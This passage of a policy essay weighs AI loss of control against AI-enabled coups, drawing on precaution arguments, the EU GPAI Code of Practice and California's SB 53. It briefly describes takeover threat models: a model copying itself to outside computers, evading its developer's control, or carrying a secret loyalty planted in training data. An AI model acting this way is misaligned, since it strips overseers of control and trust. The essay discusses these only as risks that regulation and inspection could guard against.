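This assumes that the ban would work just as well two years later. If the delay meant that the ban prevented only half as much harm, perhaps because a general already had the robots, waiting would be no better than acting now. A two-year halt on all purchases of armed robots could protect against that. If the halt cost $0.1 trillion and kept the ban fully effective, the expected gain would be $0.8 trillion. The halt would be better than simply waiting if the delay would otherwise reduce the ban's benefit by more than about 8%.

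Low resilience therefore favours research, monitoring and reversible steps, as long as the information arrives in time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, similarly warns that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, and proposes deferring some risks until developers know more about the capabilities involved. But it also says that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable for severe harms.

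Governments can speed up the arrival of evidence. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get. It distinguishes rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on an ingredient in the food industry, from rules about how they do it, such as a requirement for nutrition labels. It argues that a lack of evidence can justify postponing the first kind of rule but is a reason to introduce the second kind sooner. Its 15 proposals for AI include registering advanced models, reporting incidents, requiring independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers.

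Casper and colleagues also point to industries that used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Such cases are a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay. But the danger in these cases turned out to be real, so they don't show how often early action would have been a mistake.

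In international law, the Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the alarm among leading AI experts is enough to bring AI under this principle. Even if the principle does cover AI, judging whether a measure is cost-effective still requires estimating how probable the harm is and how much prevention costs.

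A direct precedent is the worst evidence to wait for. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart. The first direct precedent for lasting global control by AI systems, or by a few people, would be that control itself, and nobody would then be in a position to apply the lesson.

Waiting for evidence is less hopeless when the takeover would be limited to one state, but it is still risky. The rest of the world could learn from a first AI-enabled coup in a small country, but if that coup happened in the country with the most advanced AI, the plotters might expand from there before any other country had changed its laws. An AI takeover of a small state could also serve as a warning if other governments noticed it. Uuk and colleagues caution that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace them to an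 AI system or recover from them.

### Safety measures that concentrate power

The only downside in the formula so far is a measure's cost, but a measure against one threat can also make the other worse. Suppose a government moves all advanced AI development into a single secure project to prevent loss of control. Fewer companies would race each other, and inspectors would have only one site to watch. But a few officials would have exclusive access to the best systems, which is one of Forethought's three risk factors for a coup. If the project cut the risk of loss of control from 2.6% to 1.6% but raised the risk of power concentration from 4.1% to 6.1%, it would do more harm than good even if it were free.

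Companies could benefit in the same way. El Louadi argues that warnings about superintelligence let the dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and escape competition law. The warnings may still be true, but this is a reason to prefer rules that don't require governments to trust a few firms.

Measures against coups can backfire as well. Giving many companies and countries access to the most advanced models would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it would also create more places from which a misaligned system could escape and more competitors tempted to neglect safety.

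Other measures help against both threats. Inspectors who look for hidden aims in an AI system may find a secret loyalty to a chief executive or a goal that nobody intended. If the $3 billion programme of tests removed 2% of each risk, and the two outcomes didn't overlap, its expected benefit would be about $40 billion, compared with about $16 billion for loss of control alone. A government that can't decide which threat is more serious can start with measures like these.

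### What laws and companies cover

Historical precedent supports stricter rules for power concentration than for loss of control, but two of the main sets of AI rules are stricter about loss of control.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code requires developers to always assess four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. "Concentration of power" appears only in a list of examples to consider when identifying other risks.

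*Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), from EPD, a network of pro-democracy organisations, complains that the code mentions risks to democracy only under manipulation. That is overstated, because the code's list of examples also includes risks to democratic processes. But a developer could read the list, decide that coups were not a serious risk for its model, and not assess them further. The EU AI Act leaves room for a stronger rule, since its *Recital 110* covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on democratic processes, and an effect can be reasonably foreseeable without a precedent.

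Some of the code's security rules would help against both threats. Developers have to protect themselves against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself to outside computers. They also have to check training data for signs of tampering, and this might reveal a secret loyalty planted by an engineer. These checks would do much less to stop a chief executive who could give orders to the people running them.

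After the veto, California passed *SB 53* (2025), which a State Assembly analysis calls "very light-touch". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These measures place little burden on developers and produce evidence, much like those that Casper and colleagues propose.

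The law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This list includes loss of control but not coups. If a president used robots to surround the legislature without killing anyone, the incident would probably fall outside the definition, because the robots would be under human control and there might be few injuries. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so robots that the military had lawfully bought and deployed might be exempt until someone misused them.

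Developers' safety frameworks are likely to have the same gap. A company can satisfy SB 53 with a framework that never mentions coups. Developers who follow the EU code can use the four risks it requires them to consider as the main categories of their frameworks, and at least one has done so.

This pattern doesn't show that lawmakers think AI takeover is more likely than a coup. They wrote these rules for companies that build models, and a model that evades control is plainly the developer's problem. Coups are already illegal, and officials have little reason to draft rules against their own misuse of AI. Governments with access to the same historical record have also made different choices. Uuk and colleagues report that South Korea's AI safety institute covers loss of control, while the American one focuses on cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

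However, existing laws against coups are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because an AI-enabled coup could bypass the soldiers, police and officials who enforce them. Requiring developers to also assess their models for secret loyalties would add little burden, so by the formula above, even a low credence would justify it.

### Persuading people who doubt misalignment

Davidson suggests that the risk of coups could persuade people who aren't convinced by the evidence of misalignment. Governments that won't slow AI development to prevent AI takeover might slow it to prevent AI-enabled coups, and the slowdown would achieve many of the same goals. This could work because people can believe that a general might misuse a robot army without having a view on what motivates AI.

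The case for a slowdown would still need enough evidence to justify the slowdown's downsides. Familiarity with coups makes the argument easier to understand, but it doesn't make an AI-enabled coup more likely. People persuaded by the comparison with past coups may also choose measures other than a slowdown. For example, a politician who fears a coup by rivals might try to put loyal allies in charge of the leading AI company. That would do nothing about misalignment and would make it easier for the politician's own side to carry out a coup.
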